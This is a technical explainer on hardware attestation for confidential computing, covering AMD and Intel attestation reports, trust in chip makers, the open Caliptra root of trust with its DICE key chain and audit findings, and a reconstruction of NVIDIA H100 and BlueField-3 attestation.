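AMD's privilege levels run from 0, the most privileged, to 3, and each report states a level. Software in the guest can request a report only for its own level or a less privileged one. A virtual TPM at level 0 can therefore put the hash of its attestation key in the 64 bytes of guest-supplied data in a level 0 report. An intruder who controls the operating system at level 2 can get reports only for levels 2 and 3, so a verifier that requires level 0 would reject the intruder's key. The verifier can then follow the chain from AMD's certificate to the report, the virtual TPM's key and the TPM's quote. This gives an SEV-SNP guest the run-time registers that its own report lacks.

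A virtual TPM can also hold the guest's disk key, and CENSUS compares this with storing the key at an outside *key broker*. The broker releases the key only after checking an attestation report and can refuse to release it at any later start, but the guest cannot start without a network connection to the broker. If the key is sealed in the virtual TPM, the guest can start without that connection, but nobody outside can revoke the key.

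The CPU can also derive a storage key directly. With Intel TDX, the guest chooses which RTMRs and settings the key depends on, and the key is bound to the physical server, so a guest that moves to another server gets a different one (Intel, 2026). AMD offers a similar chip-bound key. It also offers a key that the guest keeps when it moves, derived from a root key supplied by the guest's migration helper.

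### Trust in the chip maker

The customer no longer has to trust the operator's firmware, but now depends heavily on one chip maker. Intel or AMD designs the processor, certifies its keys, writes the firmware that takes the measurements and decides which versions count as up to date.

CENSUS's most serious criticism concerns the certification key in step 2 of Intel's procedure. Normally, a device generates its own key pair and sends only the public half to a certificate authority. Intel's service can certify the processor's key without receiving the public half, because it can derive the private half itself. CENSUS concludes that Intel could alter the measurements in a quote and re-sign it without breaking the certificate chain, though this would be malicious and CENSUS calls it unlikely.

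A dishonest chip maker could also put a back door in the processor, so no form of attestation can remove the need to trust it. Intel's possession of the key adds a further risk. A back door has to be in the customer's server, but anyone who steals the key from Intel, or can compel Intel to use it, could produce a false quote without touching any server. AMD's VLEK carries a similar risk because AMD holds the seeds. Researchers have also stolen signing keys from servers, in the TEE.fail attack.

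CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from published source code and got the same hash as Intel's signed version. In April 2025 it could not do this for the TDX module because Intel offered no equivalent tools, so customers had to accept the module's hash in the quote on trust. Google provided a way to check the MRTD of its virtual firmware, but the firmware's source code was not public. Customers therefore still relied on firmware from the operator that they could not inspect, although the CPU now measured it.

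AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for a flaw that let an attacker run their own code in the firmware that signs the reports. AMD released the fix for its EPYC 9005 server chips in November 2025 and for the embedded versions in April 2026. In principle, such an attacker could make a chip sign false reports until the operator installed the fix.

One response is to require a second signature from a different root of trust. In the CNCF design, each server has a physical TPM with a key certified by an authority that the customer's company or its industry can run. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hypervisor forwards the virtual TPM's certificate request to the physical TPM, which works with that authority to issue the certificate. The verifier checks this certificate chain as well as the CPU's own report. The first version is in production on processors from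 the Chinese company Hygon, and support for AMD and Intel was still in development when CNCF described it.

This helps against a chip maker that forges quotes if the verifier requires both reports, because the forger would also need a certificate from the other authority. It helps less against the operator, who controls both the server that holds the physical TPM and the hypervisor that forwards the request. It does not protect against a flaw in the CPU's memory isolation, which would expose the data even if both signatures were genuine.

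The other response is to have a party independent of the chip maker judge the evidence. Intel offers a verification service, Intel Trust Authority, which it has extended to combined reports on CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs (Intel, 2026). CENSUS found a bug in the service and advises customers to compare its verdict with the original quote. CENSUS also verified quotes without the service, using only the certificates, revocation lists and version data that Intel publishes.

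The command-line tool in Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* contains AMD's top two certificates. The IETF draft defines a common format for reference values, so that each tool does not need its own. An independent verifier can apply its own policy and detect a wrong verdict from the vendor's service, but it still has to accept the vendor's root certificate, and it would accept a quote that Intel had forged with its own keys.

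## Caliptra: an open root of trust built into accelerator chips

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware, whereas the measuring and signing hardware in Intel's and AMD's processors is proprietary, so customers who rely on its reports have to trust a design they cannot read. Those reports also leave out the accelerators. Unlike Titan, which is a separate chip, Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of the chip it is built into.

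### Why four companies share one design

Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA founded Caliptra and published it in October 2022, according to slides from the 2023 Hot Chips conference. At the time, some chips in a server had a root of trust designed by their maker and others had none. The Open Compute Project, through which the founders announced Caliptra, explained that a separate chip on the motherboard had often made up for these differences. That was no longer enough for confidential computing, which requires each chip to prove its own state. The founders wanted every chip to do this in the same way and outsiders to be able to inspect how.

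The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, now maintains the code. According to the version 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), another reason to move the root of trust inside the chip is that an attacker with reasonable skill can defeat a separate guard chip's checks through its exposed wiring.

Anyone may contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip. The four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides.

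### What the chip maker still has to supply

Caliptra's core gives a chip an identity, stores its measurements and signs reports of them. The CHIPS Alliance keeps the core small so that competing chipmakers can agree on it, and expects them to use the published circuits and firmware unchanged.

The chipmaker still has to adapt Caliptra's circuits to a factory's process, add analogue parts and physical protection, test the finished chips and obtain any security certification. It also supplies the fuses, memory that the factory can write only once, and must prevent any replaceable firmware on the chip from reading the fuses that hold Caliptra's secrets.

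The maker also decides whether each chip's own random number generator produces its secret or outside equipment generates it and injects it into the fuses. A maker that injects the secret could keep a copy and impersonate the chip. CENSUS makes a similar criticism of Intel's certification keys. The certificate fields in the specification do not record which method the factory used.

The maker's certificate authority then certifies the chip's first key. In version 1.0, an attacker who controlled the connection between the chip and the authority could submit their own request and obtain a genuine certificate for a fake device. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests.

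### How DICE derives keys from firmware

Caliptra uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard, to derive its attestation key partly from a measurement of the device's software. The key therefore changes when the software changes, whereas a TPM's attestation key stays the same.

1. The chip holds a *unique device secret* (UDS), a random number that differs from chip to chip.
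2. After a reset, boot code in read-only memory hashes the first firmware that can change. It combines this hash with the secret in a keyed one-way function, which produces a new secret for that firmware.
3. The boot code generates a key pair from the new secret. The same secret always gives the same pair.
4. The boot code uses its own key to sign a certificate that contains the new public key and the firmware's measurement. It then locks away its own secret and starts the firmware, which receives only the new secret and key.
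5. That firmware does the same for the next layer, and so on.

The toy function from the first section illustrates the effect if we replace register values with secrets: new secret = (7 × old secret + m + 3) mod 101. Suppose the chip's secret is 30, the first firmware's measurement is 12 and the second's is 40.

| Case | First firmware's secret | Second firmware's secret |
|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | 23 | 2 |
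| Second firmware changed (41) | 23 | 3 |
| First firmware changed (13) | 24 | 9 |
| Approved firmware on another chip (secret 31) | 30 | 51 |

Changing a layer changes its secret and all later secrets, but not the earlier ones. The altered second firmware has the secret 3 and cannot sign with the key derived from 2, because the real function, unlike the toy one, is one-way.

As with AMD's versioned keys, corrected firmware gets a new secret, which an intruder cannot compute from the old one. Theft of the UDS is far worse, because the thief can derive the keys for any firmware.

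### Caliptra's chain of keys

Caliptra keeps its UDS seed, 512 random bits, encrypted in the fuses. The decryption key is part of the circuit design, so all chips of that design share it. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker will eventually take a chip apart to get this key, and that the key will be worthless within a number of quarters. The seed's main protection is the shielding of the fuses, which should be strong enough that an attacker can't read them without destroying the chip.

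At a full restart, the hardware decrypts the seed, uses it to derive the first key and erases the decrypted copy. Caliptra's read-only code then starts the *first mutable code* (FMC), a small program whose main job is to load the runtime firmware that provides Caliptra's services.

| Key | New input | Certified by | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the factory identity | UDS | Chip maker | Never |
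| LDevID, the owner's identity | Random value that the owner burns into fuses | IDevID | When the owner adds a new value |
| AliasFMC | FMC's hash, debug state, owner's public key | LDevID | When any of these changes |
| AliasRT | Runtime firmware's hash | AliasFMC | When the runtime firmware changes |
| Leaf keys | Measurements of the rest of the chip and Caliptra's update history | AliasRT | When any of these changes |

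The owner's identity key, the LDevID, protects against theft of the UDS before delivery. When a new chip arrives, the owner has it burn a fresh random value into its fuses, and a thief who copied the UDS at the factory cannot derive the LDevID that results. The thief could still use the stolen factory identity to certify a false LDevID, so the owner has to register the genuine one over a connection that nobody can intercept, and afterwards reject any other. Burning in a new value is optional, and the fuses have room for only a few. It does not help if somebody reads the fuses later, for instance while the chip is away for repair.

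Caliptra erases its secrets when somebody unlocks its own debug port, and the AliasFMC certificate includes a debug flag that a verifier can check.

### One firmware update, key by key

Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware without restarting the chip. CHIPS Alliance considers three firmware versions, of which A and C are presumed good and B has a known flaw. Suppose one accelerator updates from A to B to C and another directly from A to C.

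At each update, the read-only code checks the chip maker's and the owner's signatures on the new firmware. It also compares the firmware's security version with a minimum in the fuses, unless rollback protection has been switched off. Caliptra measures that setting too. An update without a restart cannot replace the FMC, so IDevID, LDevID and AliasFMC stay the same. The FMC then hashes the new runtime firmware, derives a new AliasRT key and certifies it. The leaf keys also change.

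The AliasRT key depends on the version now running, not on earlier ones, so it cannot be used to tell whether the accelerator ever ran B. Caliptra addresses this with two registers. PCR2 holds the current runtime measurement, and PCR3 accumulates all runtime measurements since the last full restart. With toy measurements of 12 for A, 40 for B and 9 for C, and one measurement per update, the registers hold the following values.

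| Path | PCR2 | PCR3 |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 12 | 16 |
| A to B to C | 12 | 38 |

To check whether an accelerator has run B, a remote verifier sends a nonce and receives the certificates, the value of PCR3, an event log and a signature on the nonce.

1. It checks the certificates for the identity keys and compares the FMC's hash with its reference value.
2. It reads the AliasRT certificate to find out which runtime firmware is running. If that is B, it rejects the accelerator, because flawed firmware might misreport everything that follows.
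3. If C is running, it trusts C to have copied PCR3 correctly into the leaf key's certificate. It replays the log, gets 38 and finds B in the list.
4. It checks the leaf key's signature on the nonce, which shows that the evidence is current.

Caliptra keeps the measurements of other parts of the accelerator in ordinary working memory, so an intruder who exploited B's flaw while B was running could have altered them. The intruder could not have removed B from PCR3. A verifier that finds B in the log therefore has good reason to distrust the other measurements until the accelerator has restarted completely.

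The owner can also lose access to secrets because the leaf keys depend on the accelerator's history. An accelerator that reached C through B has different leaf keys after it restarts directly into C. If the owner had sealed a secret in an outside TPM so that only the old leaf key could open it, the secret would be lost. Caliptra can predict the new public key before the restart so that the owner can seal the secret again, but a running version of Caliptra's firmware cannot make this prediction for a different version.

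### Measuring the rest of the chip

An accelerator runs far more firmware than Caliptra's own. In version 1.x, and in the *passive mode* of later versions, the surrounding SoC measures this other firmware and stores the results in Caliptra.

1. The SoC's read-only boot code and Caliptra's start at the same time, and the SoC waits for a signal that Caliptra is ready.
2. The SoC's boot code loads its first firmware, hashes it and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it.
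3. Each stage does the same for the next. Caliptra checks and measures its own firmware.

Before its runtime firmware starts, Caliptra can hold only eight measurements from the SoC. If the SoC sends more, Caliptra must disable attestation until the next full restart, since the report would be incomplete.

This arrangement shares a weakness with the TPM, which also records whatever the firmware sends it. In *Caliptra Security Assessment*, an audit by NCC Group, Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) point out that the true root of trust for measurement is the part of the SoC that loads Caliptra's firmware, and that Caliptra cannot measure this part. A customer who reads all of Caliptra's code still learns nothing about the chip maker's own code that takes the first measurement. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for version 2.1 lists false measurements from the SoC as a threat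 but gives no countermeasure next to that entry.

Version 2.0 added a *subsystem mode* that narrows the gap. Caliptra receives its own firmware from the BMC or a similar component and checks the signatures. It then checks a signed manifest that lists the expected hashes of the SoC's other firmware, including the firmware for a second small processor that runs the maker's own security code. When an image arrives, Caliptra hashes it in hardware and, only if the hash matches, signals that the image may run. The BMC supplies the files, but any file it alters will fail these checks. The maker still has to design the rest of the chip so that no processor starts without Caliptra's signal.

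Some parts of a chip can restart or change firmware on their own, and Caliptra keeps a counter for each. Suppose a part starts with firmware A, resets once, updates to B and resets twice more. The counter reads 4, and the accumulated measurement covers the sequence A, A, B, B, B. The verifier's log needs only two entries, A at 0 and B at 2, to reconstruct the sequence.

### Keys and registers that firmware cannot read or rewrite

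Caliptra has 32 registers of 384 bits each. Four hold the current and accumulated measurements of its own firmware and settings, and one holds the measurements the SoC submits. The remaining 27 are available for further measurements.

Private keys sit in a *key vault*, hardware storage that even Caliptra's own firmware cannot read. The firmware refers to a key by a handle, for example when selecting a key for the signing circuit. The vault can also restrict a key to one purpose, such as signing. An intruder who took over the runtime firmware might be able to misuse its key while in control, but could not copy the key for use elsewhere.

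Caliptra reports measurements in two ways. The first is a PCR quote, in which the hardware signs the register values. According to the Hot Chips slides, firmware can request the signature but cannot choose the key or change the values. The second is the *DICE Protection Environment* (DPE), which lets other parts of the chip use keys that Caliptra derives for them. For example, when a processor in a GPU answers a verifier's request over the SPDM protocol, it can have Caliptra sign the answer with a leaf key. The leaf key's certificate lists the measurements used to derive the key, and the DPE blocks use of the key once those measurements are out of date.

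### From version 1.0 to 2.1

| | 1.x | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 (specification of 1.0) | July 2025 (specification) | October 2025 (announcement) |
| SoC firmware | SoC deposits measurements | Caliptra can also check images and authorise them to run | As in 2.0 |
| Signatures on firmware | ECDSA, optionally with LMS | ECDSA, optionally with LMS or ML-DSA | As in 2.0 |
| Signatures on certificates | ECDSA | ECDSA and ML-DSA | As in 2.0 |
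| Other additions | Faster signature checks (1.1) | Control of fuses and the chip's life cycle, recovery of firmware | ML-KEM, keys for encrypted storage |

A large quantum computer could break ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. Version 1.0 offered LMS, a scheme built from hash functions, as extra protection for firmware updates. An LMS key can sign only a limited number of messages, 32,768 with Caliptra's settings. That is plenty for firmware releases but a poor fit for a chip that may sign reports for years. Version 1.x therefore still relied on ECDSA for its identity and reports, and an attacker with a quantum computer could work out a chip's private key from its public one and forge them.

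Version 2.0 adds ML-DSA-87, a quantum-resistant scheme without that limit, to every certificate in the chain alongside ECDSA. An attacker would have to break both schemes to fool a verifier that checks both signatures. ML-DSA-87 signatures are larger, at 4,627 bytes compared with 96 for ECDSA, and the scheme needs larger circuits. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports 1,640,145 logic gates for the whole subsystem, of which 521,368, nearly a third, are in the block for quantum-resistant cryptography.

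Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM, which two parties can use to agree on a secret key. According to *Caliptra 2.1* on Microsoft's blog (Bryankel, 2025), this counters attackers who record encrypted traffic now, hoping to decrypt it later. Version 2.1 also manages keys for self-encrypting storage drives.

Work on version 2.2 was under way in 2026. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks for October on loading firmware over USB and on wider testing of the circuits. Another talk covered a standard way for data-centre operators to install their own certificates on a chip. Until then, operators had needed a separate method for each maker. Caliptra's maintainers are expected to adopt the standard, which could let an operator rely less on the maker's certificate authority after the first check.

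### What reviewers found

NCC Group audited Caliptra in August and September 2023, before the first release, under the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme. The programme sets common rules for independent security reviews, so each customer does not have to commission its own. Two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra's read-only code, FMC and runtime firmware. They reported 26 findings: none critical, two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

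One high-risk flaw in the code that checks Caliptra's firmware could let a malicious SoC make Caliptra verify a clean image but load and run an altered one. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and its check that it had exclusive use of the circuit could be interrupted, which gave the SoC a chance to interfere. The Supermicro controller similarly ran different bytes from those it had checked.

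The other high-risk flaw was in the DPE. When one part of the chip created a new key, Caliptra could change a setting that other parts' keys depended on. Caliptra might then sign a report with a different key from the one in the certificate it had just issued, so a verifier would reject a genuine chip.

The Caliptra team fixed both, and NCC Group retested the fixes in October. The audit's summary says every finding was correctly fixed, but its table lists one informational item as "Risk Accepted". Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. But the code contained hundreds of blocks where programmers had switched off some of Rust's checks, too many to review in the time available.

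The audit is good evidence that experts could find serious flaws in the open code and that the team repaired them quickly. It provides little evidence about version 2.0, which added a second processor, new cryptography and a new way of starting the chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's slides, S.A.F.E. reviewers have examined the circuits as well as the firmware. Bryankel mentions independent reviews and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a design. Neither source gives the findings.

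Caspia Technologies (2026) published a less favourable assessment in May 2026. It ran its commercial tool for finding security flaws in circuit designs on Caliptra's more than 300,000 lines of hardware code and reported 10 critical and over 50 high-priority findings. The company was advertising the tool, and a flagged line of code is not a demonstrated attack. Caspia published details of only one type of problem, which concerns the numbers a circuit uses to represent its internal states. If the numbers for "locked" and "unlocked" differ by a single bit, one electrical glitch may be enough to switch the circuit from one to the other.

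That finding is plausible because NCC Group raised the same issue in 2023 and recommended codes that differ in several bits. The team then opened a task to improve the encoding of the chip's security state. Caspia said it was sharing its results with industry contacts to help correct the problems.

### Protection against physical attacks

Caliptra's threat model includes attackers who glitch the chip by disturbing its power supply or who record the radiation it emits, but excludes those who remove the lid of the chip's package. In 2023 its defences against glitches were mainly in software. The read-only code inserted random delays and counted function calls to detect any that a glitch had skipped, but some critical functions lacked this protection. Kisliakov and colleagues considered these software defences of limited value against an attacker who can keep trying, and recommended hardware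 sensors that detect abnormal voltage or timing.

Chip makers can buy some of this protection. Rambus sells a block that sits next to an unmodified Caliptra core and adds defences against glitches and side channels, according to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*. PUFsecurity sells PUFrt, which generates a chip's unique secret, stores data in one-time programmable memory and supplies random numbers (PUFsecurity, 2026). In October 2026 the company announced that PUFrt had passed a S.A.F.E. assessment of its resistance to fault injection and side-channel attacks.

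The PUFrt result covers the storage where a Caliptra chip might keep its most valuable secret, but not Caliptra's signing circuits, which use keys derived from that secret and could leak them. PUFsecurity's announcement also omits the number of attempts and the equipment the laboratory used, the details that made the Chinese chip standard's tests informative.

### Which chips contain it

CHIPS Alliance's 2.0 specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning the companies had committed to include it in future products. The specification does not name the products or confirm that any had shipped.

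The clearest examples of Caliptra in products are chips that manage or secure servers. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into its server security chip, where Caliptra checks the firmware of the chip's other security block before that firmware runs. PUFsecurity reports that its part is in Caliptra products from ASPEED, a leading supplier of BMCs, and in security systems from several memory manufacturers.

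Makers' own statements that a particular AI accelerator contains Caliptra are much harder to find. AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series of data-centre GPUs in July with secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections", but its announcement does not mention Caliptra. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports that the root of trust in AMD's new server CPU has quantum-resistant cryptography, which would fit Caliptra 2.0 but also other designs. Kelly's slides on Microsoft's hardware state that every new Azure server in 2025 received a security chip, but that chip was the Azure Integrated HSM, which stores keys.

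The accelerators may still include Caliptra despite these omissions, because a product launch need not list every block in a chip. A customer with access to a chip's certificates could check. The specification fixes the names in the certificates that Caliptra generates, such as "Caliptra 1.0 LDevID", and the chain above them should lead to the chip maker's certificate authority.

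## NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but its H100 GPU uses a proprietary root of trust. The H100, part of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. In its confidential mode, the GPU keeps a confidential virtual machine's data in a protected region of its memory, blocks the host from that region and signs a report on its own firmware. NVIDIA publishes overviews of this mode but no full specification, and most of the firmware is secret, so outsiders have had to work out many details by observing the software that communicates with the GPU.

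### Reconstructing a closed design

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, carried out at IBM Research and Ohio State University. The researchers used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine.

Researchers could not monitor the processors inside the GPU, so they recorded what went in and out. NVIDIA publishes the source code of two of its drivers, and the researchers added code to log each exchange with the GPU's security processors. CUDA, the NVIDIA software that runs programs on the GPU, is closed-source, so they replaced libraries it calls, including the OpenSSL encryption library, with modified versions that logged the calls. They also captured certificates and reports as they passed through NVIDIA's attestation tool. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which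 give more detail than its overviews but use legal wording broad enough to cover many designs.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for some parts of the design than for others.

| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How the driver delivers firmware to the GPU | Observed in the open-source driver |
| Certificates and format of the report | Observed by capturing them |
| Order in which the GPU's processors start | An NVIDIA engineer's forum answer |
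| Which processor signs the report | Inferred from patents, and disputed |
| How CUDA protects the programs it launches | The team's own speculation |

### From the external chip to the GPU's firmware

Three processors on the H100 take part in its start-up. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the GPU and manages its resources. SEC2, the secure processor, decrypts and verifies data arriving from the host. Some boards also have an external root-of-trust chip, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

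1. The external chip, if there is one, authenticates the FSP's firmware and loads it. This chip also controls the board's flash memory and any updates to it.
2. The FSP's own read-only boot code checks the same firmware again. A board without the external chip has only this check.
3. The driver places two more pieces of GPU firmware in ordinary system memory. One is a small loader, the GSP's first mutable code, and the other is the GSP's main firmware, the resource manager. NVIDIA ships both with the driver, so a driver update also changes the firmware that runs on the GPU.
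4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and starts it.
5. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.
6. The GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step, because it happens entirely inside the GPU.

In steps 4 and 5, the GPU copies the firmware before checking it. A hostile host can write to ordinary system memory, so it could otherwise swap the firmware between the check and the launch. Auditors found a similar flaw in Caliptra.

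The message in step 4 contains both the signature and the public key for checking it. An attacker could sign altered firmware with their own key and send the matching public key, so the check prevents this only if the FSP also recognises the key as NVIDIA's. Outsiders have to assume that it does, because the FSP's code is closed.

Step 4 is simpler than the equivalent step on Ampere, the previous generation. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, an Ampere driver had to extract code from the GPU's start-up firmware and run it in several stages on two processors. On Hopper, the driver waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot and then sends it a single message.

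### The identity key and the attestation key

NVIDIA burns a private 384-bit elliptic-curve identity key into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. The GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as Caliptra does. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the GPU's attestation reports.

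The GPU keeps its measurements in a separate block of 64 hardware registers, which firmware can extend but not overwrite. NVIDIA decides what each register holds. The measurements cover firmware and selected settings, because hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would produce values that nobody could predict. Some registers record errors or user choices. These have no reference value, so the customer has to decide whether the recorded events are acceptable.

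Sources disagree about which processor signs the report. Gu and colleagues infer from the patents that SEC2 signs it and that only SEC2 can access the identity key. They also cite a 2023 talk in which NVIDIA staff assigned attestation to the FSP. The NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread said that an isolated partition of the GSP signs the report. The certificates lend some support to the engineer's account, since Gu and colleagues found that the identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot code.

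Gu and colleagues compare only the FSP and SEC2, and see no security difference between them because both are inside the trusted boundary. A customer who trusts all of NVIDIA's firmware could extend that reasoning to the GSP. However, the choice of processor matters for estimating how easily an attacker could misuse the signing key. The GSP takes commands only from the driver in the operating system's kernel, while SEC2 also accepts work from ordinary programs, so a flaw in SEC2's firmware might be exposed to more attackers than the same flaw in the GSP's.

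### How a verifier checks an H100

The verifier can run inside the confidential virtual machine or as a service elsewhere. Gu and colleagues traced the version inside the machine.

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which NVIDIA calls the provisioner, model and root certificates.
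2. It discards the root certificate from the driver and uses its own copy. Otherwise, an altered driver could supply a complete false chain ending at a false root.
3. It checks each signature and asks NVIDIA's online service, with a fresh nonce, whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. It requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the GPU's driver and start-up firmware. It checks the report's signature and nonce, and that the firmware identified in the attestation certificate matches the report.
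5. It downloads two signed reference manifests from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the start-up firmware, and checks their signatures and certificates.
6. It compares the measurements in the report with the manifests' reference values. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.
7. If every check passes, the user can set the GPU to "ready", and CUDA programs can then run on it.

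*GPU Claims* lists 31 results that NVIDIA's verifier returns for each GPU, including one for most of these checks. One result confirms that no measurement record has a value in both manifests, because the verifier would then have two competing references.

The verifier chooses the manifests by the versions in the report. If an operator installs an old driver with a known vulnerability, the verifier downloads the old manifest and all the measurements match. The customer can catch this with a policy that sets a minimum driver version, since the version is among the results. NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate behind the old manifest, but the comparison passes until it does.

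The results also include whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. The host chooses the mode the GPU starts in. One option is a developer mode that follows the same workflow as confidential mode but with its protections disabled. A customer who checked only for a valid signature from a genuine H100 could accept a GPU in that mode.

The GPU's identity certificate stays the same when the firmware changes, so services that compare reports can recognise the same GPU. TPM designers took care to prevent such matching, but the permanent identity is useful for counting or tracking AI chips.

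### What the host can still reach

In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
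| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides nearly everything, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. The team could not tell what most of them do because NVIDIA does not document them, and asked NVIDIA why they need to stay open.

The GPU and the driver also exchange commands through system memory that the host can read. Before the resource manager starts, the driver and the GSP agree on a secret over the SPDM protocol and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The team found that the keys protect the contents of commands but not all the information around them. For example, the queues of commands to the GSP have unencrypted headers. An attacker on the host could read these headers to follow the GPU's activity, or alter the pointers in them to repeat, reorder or skip commands. SEC2 cannot encrypt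 its output, so its signals confirming that it has erased memory are also unprotected.

Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate stealing a customer's data by these routes, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. But an H100 with these weaknesses would pass attestation, because the weaknesses are part of the approved design.

NVIDIA added countermeasures against fault injection in the generations before Hopper. It does not encrypt the GPU's main memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, because it considers the package secure against everyday physical attack tools. Gu and colleagues leave out of scope any attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside it. Such an attack would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip.

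### BlueField-3's better documented chain

NVIDIA discloses more about the BlueField-3 data-processing unit, the network processor that Eclypsium's researchers compromised. Its *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, L1 to L6, and specifies where each is stored and what the last two cover.

| Certificate | Origin | Contents described by NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Included in the firmware image | Upper part of the chain |
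| L4 | Installed during production, in write-protected memory | Pre-installed part of the device's chain |
| L5 | Generated at each start | Hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can change |
| L6 | Generated at each start | Hash of the runtime firmware |

The chip signs the measurements with the private key for L6. L5 and L6 exist only in the chip's volatile memory, so the chip recreates them at every start.

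The H100's certificate chain, as Gu and colleagues describe it, has one certificate for the firmware-dependent key, while BlueField-3's has two. Having two lets a verifier tell from the certificates alone whether a change affected the early firmware or only the runtime firmware. On the H100, the verifier needs the measurement records to tell.

Owners can install their own certificate chains on BlueField-3 alongside NVIDIA's, but none of the five certificates in the H100's chain comes from the owner. NVIDIA (2026) states that the external root-of-trust chips on its boards support only certificates rooted in NVIDIA's own.

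Even with good documentation, a verifier has to handle BlueField-3 differently from other devices. NVIDIA followed an early draft of a Trusted Computing Group standard and put the firmware hashes in a certificate field that the Group's registry reserves for a different kind of record, so a general-purpose verifier that follows the registry might fail to read them. NVIDIA's reference files also omit some of the measurements, and customers who want to check those have to find the expected values elsewhere.

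### Changes in Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, extends the protected area to more GPUs but keeps much the same root of trust. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each Blackwell GPU and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. According to the Linux documentation, Blackwell has the same start-up sequence as Hopper, which does not involve SEC2. However, Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver suggesting that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also start the GSP by a similar process. They interpret this as NVIDIA moving early security functions into SEC2.

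The clearest change from Hopper to Blackwell is that Blackwell systems with up to eight GPUs encrypt the traffic between those GPUs. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections and switches. On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe lets one confidential virtual machine use eight GPUs and four switches. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. An attacker who tapped an NVLink connection could therefore read data from GPUs that had all passed attestation.

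Blackwell was also meant to simplify the link to the host. Hopper GPUs cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts data into a shared "bounce buffer", and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a replacement in which the GPU joins the machine's trusted environment and hardware encrypts the link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this design.

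Software support came later than the hardware. Gu and colleagues cite release notes for a later NVIDIA driver in which both generations still used the buffers, and report that Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026. The Blackwell system measured in June for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still used them. Gu and colleagues found metadata leaks on the H100 that came from this kind of shared memory, but they did not test Blackwell.

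For Rubin, the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 describes the resulting problem of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. It also mentions "out of band" attestation, which uses a separate management connection instead of the host's software. The external chips on Hopper boards can already report on themselves and their flash in this way. Neither source describes new keys or registers inside each GPU.

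### One company in every role

NVIDIA designs the GPU, installs its identity key, certifies that key, writes and signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. It also runs the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which it recommends as the main way to check attestation reports. A customer who uses that service relies on NVIDIA both for the evidence about the GPU and its firmware and for the judgement that this evidence matches the reference values.

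Like Intel's and AMD's reports, NVIDIA's protect the customer against the cloud operator but not against the chip maker. NVIDIA offers a local verifier for machines cut off from the internet, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date. This removes NVIDIA's role in running the verifier, but the local verifier still relies on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

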